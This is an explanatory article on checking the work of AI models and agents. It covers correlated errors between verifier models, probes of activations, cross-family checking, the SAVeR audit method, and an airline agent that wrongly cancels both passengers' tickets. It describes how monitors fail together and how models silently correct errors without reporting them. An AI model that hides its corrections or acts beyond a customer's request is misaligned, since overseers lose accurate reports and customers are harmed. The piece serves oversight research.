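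### Two checks that fail together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two verifiers accept the same false claim:

joint acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two verifiers accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains.

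Suppose each of two checks passes every right answer and 10 percent of wrong ones. Either check alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. The table shows what happens when 1,000 wrong answers go through both.

| Correlation of errors | Wrong answers that pass both checks | Likelihood ratio the second check adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 33 | 3.0 |
| 0.36 | 42 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

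The first check lets through 100 wrong answers. At a correlation of 0.8, the second check catches only 18 of them. The combined ratio is about 12, whereas assuming the checks were independent would give 100 (10 × 10).

Adding more judges has the same limitation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

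9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once.

A second model may help less as models become more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when they were both wrong. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

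Researchers can sometimes expose shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share at least one error. For a refund, one could ask each model separately whether it succeeded and whether it failed. But if both models wrongly say that it succeeded and deny that it failed, their answers contain no contradiction that would reveal the error.

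### Errors that a model detects but doesn't report

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. Researchers can record these for many examples and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about each example, such as whether the answer is right. If the probe can predict this for new examples, the activations contain information about correctness, though the model may not use it.

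Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that reason at length and found that probes of their activations could accurately predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. Some of the information about correctness was present before the model had finished writing the answer. When the researchers used a probe to decide when to stop, the models wrote 24 percent less without doing worse. The models had apparently kept working on problems they had already solved, even though their activations indicated that the answer was right.

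A probe might only be detecting that a question is hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in looped models, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Once the researchers controlled for difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across different questions. But they could still be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

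In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning and let it continue. In one example, the error led the model to conclude $20 in its reasoning, but it then gave the correct final answer of $18 without mentioning a correction. Three DeepSeek-R1 models silently recovered like this in 55 to 78 percent of grade-school math problems and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent.

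The models also recovered on newly written problems, which suggests they weren't remembering the answers. They still recovered in some cases when the researchers hid the question, so they weren't simply ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again.

Phan and colleagues then compared the activations behind correct final answers with and without a planted error. A probe could tell the two apart almost perfectly. The average difference between them gave a direction, v, which the researchers could add to the model's activations:

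h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. With α at 1, the models found about 5 percentage points more of the errors in a set of difficult math solutions, and with negative values they found fewer. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the activations changed how well the models found errors. In two of the models, the words most closely associated with v included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

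But the models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On the original problems, without planted errors, they reached the right final answer in only about 5 to 11 percent of the cases where their reasoning had gone wrong, judging by the published figures. A model can notice a planted error because it contradicts what the model would have calculated, but the model may have no competing calculation when the mistake is its own. Adding v also helped little on ordinary problems, raising the largest model's score on a 2024 math competition from 63.3 to 66.7 percent, or one more problem out of 30.

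Using a probe as the verifier wouldn't necessarily make the check more independent either. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes with pairs of models' written verdicts, after adjusting for how often each accepted a claim. Pairs of probes accepted 9.1 percent of false claims, compared with 13.3 percent for the written verdicts. The probes did better because they were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts. The probes had also been trained for the task on labeled examples, while the models had not.

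### Does a model from another family help?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including math, logic puzzles and general knowledge. A model could check its own answers, those of other models in its family (such as a larger and a smaller Llama), or those of models from other families. The study measured how much the check would improve the final answers:

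verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, or 73 percent, a gain of 13 points over the model's original 60 percent. In principle, the model can achieve this gain by trying again whenever the verifier rejects an answer. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of 0, even if most of its verdicts are right.

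The table shows the pattern for the two stronger families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, and how false acceptance changed with problem-solving ability across 21 models.

| Who checks the answer | Gain for stronger families | Wrong answers accepted by better problem-solvers |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Minimal | More |
| Another model in the family | Small | More |
| A model from another family | Largest | Slightly fewer |

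Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, which fits the idea that they share mistakes. Self-checking may also add little because some models already check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's. The phrases appeared in only 1 to 2 percent of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which gained more from checking themselves.

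Some of the advantage of checking across families may come from differences in the answers being checked. A strong model's own answers contain few obvious mistakes. When it checks other families, it also receives answers from much weaker models, whose errors are easier to find and whose accuracy has more room to improve. The comparison would be more reliable if the answers came from equally capable models.

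The type of problem also mattered. Checking helped most with math and logic puzzles and least with factual questions, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the model that gave the answer. A second model without information about an airline's fare rules can't check a claim about them, even if a different company built it.

Gorbett and colleagues are more skeptical about choosing a verifier from another model family. They had 15 open models judge the same fixed claims, using two kinds of probe, and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. With one kind of probe, errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8. With the other kind, that share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4.

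The formula for joint acceptance helps explain this, because the overlap depends on how many errors each verifier makes as well as on their correlation. Some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate than average, which offset part of the benefit. A less similar verifier may therefore be a poor choice if it is also less accurate.

The claims in the skeptical study came from existing datasets, so neither model was checking something the other had written. In the study of verifier gain, verifiers checked answers that models had written, and a verifier from the same family could have made the same mistake. That is closer to one agent checking another, so a verifier from a different family may well help agents more than the probe results suggest.

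### Auditing an agent's beliefs before it acts

An agent can also check its reasoning before an unsupported belief leads to an action. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called SAVeR. One model first produces four candidate answers with their reasoning, following instructions that make it reason in different ways, such as starting from assumptions in one and from evidence in another. The software then selects two candidates whose reasoning differs in structure.

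The model audits these step by step for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, contradictions and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. For each fault, it states what would count as a repair, changes only the affected part, and audits the result again, for up to ten rounds. In one example, an agent had to find an arena's seating capacity. One candidate gave 3,700, based on an unsourced estimate of 3,500 to 4,000. The audit flagged the estimate, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a retrieved page.

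The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA. A reasoning trace is clean if the audit finds no fault in it.

| Version | Clean reasoning traces | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| SAVeR without auditing | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| SAVeR without repair | 33.7% | 44.0% |
| Complete SAVeR | 81.4% | 43.7% |

SAVeR gave more correct answers than ordinary reasoning, but versions without the audit or the repairs did just as well, so the gain probably came from producing several candidates and choosing between them. The repairs made the reasoning look much cleaner, but Yuan and colleagues scored this with the same audit procedure that had guided the repairs. If the audit misses a certain kind of fault, the repairs will leave it in place and the score won't reflect it.

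A cleaner trace could still be useful in an agent that stores its beliefs and acts on them later. But the experiments tested only question answering, so they don't show whether fewer unsupported beliefs would lead to fewer bad actions. All the roles also ran on the same model. Asking it to reason in different ways may produce more varied candidates, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks.

### What each remedy removes

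Suppose a couple has booked a flight together, and one of them writes to the airline, "Please cancel my ticket." The airline's agent takes this to mean the whole booking and cancels both tickets.

Checking in a new conversation removes the agent's earlier messages, which seem to make it more lenient. EIR does something similar by having the model answer again from stored evidence without its earlier reasoning. But the same model may interpret "my ticket" the same way again, in which case it will approve the cancellation for the same reason it made it.

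A model from another family catches some of these shared mistakes because it may read the request differently. It can't catch a mistake that most models would make, and if it sees only the agent's summary ("I have cancelled the booking as requested"), it may miss that there were two passengers.

A checker that queries the booking system doesn't have to trust any model's account of what happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists checking beliefs against the environment as one of the controls that would have addressed the failures it examined. In this case, the system would show that both tickets are cancelled. If the checker looks only at whether the cancellation went through, it will approve the mistake. It has to compare the result with the customer's message and, if the wording is unclear, ask the customer which ticket they meant.
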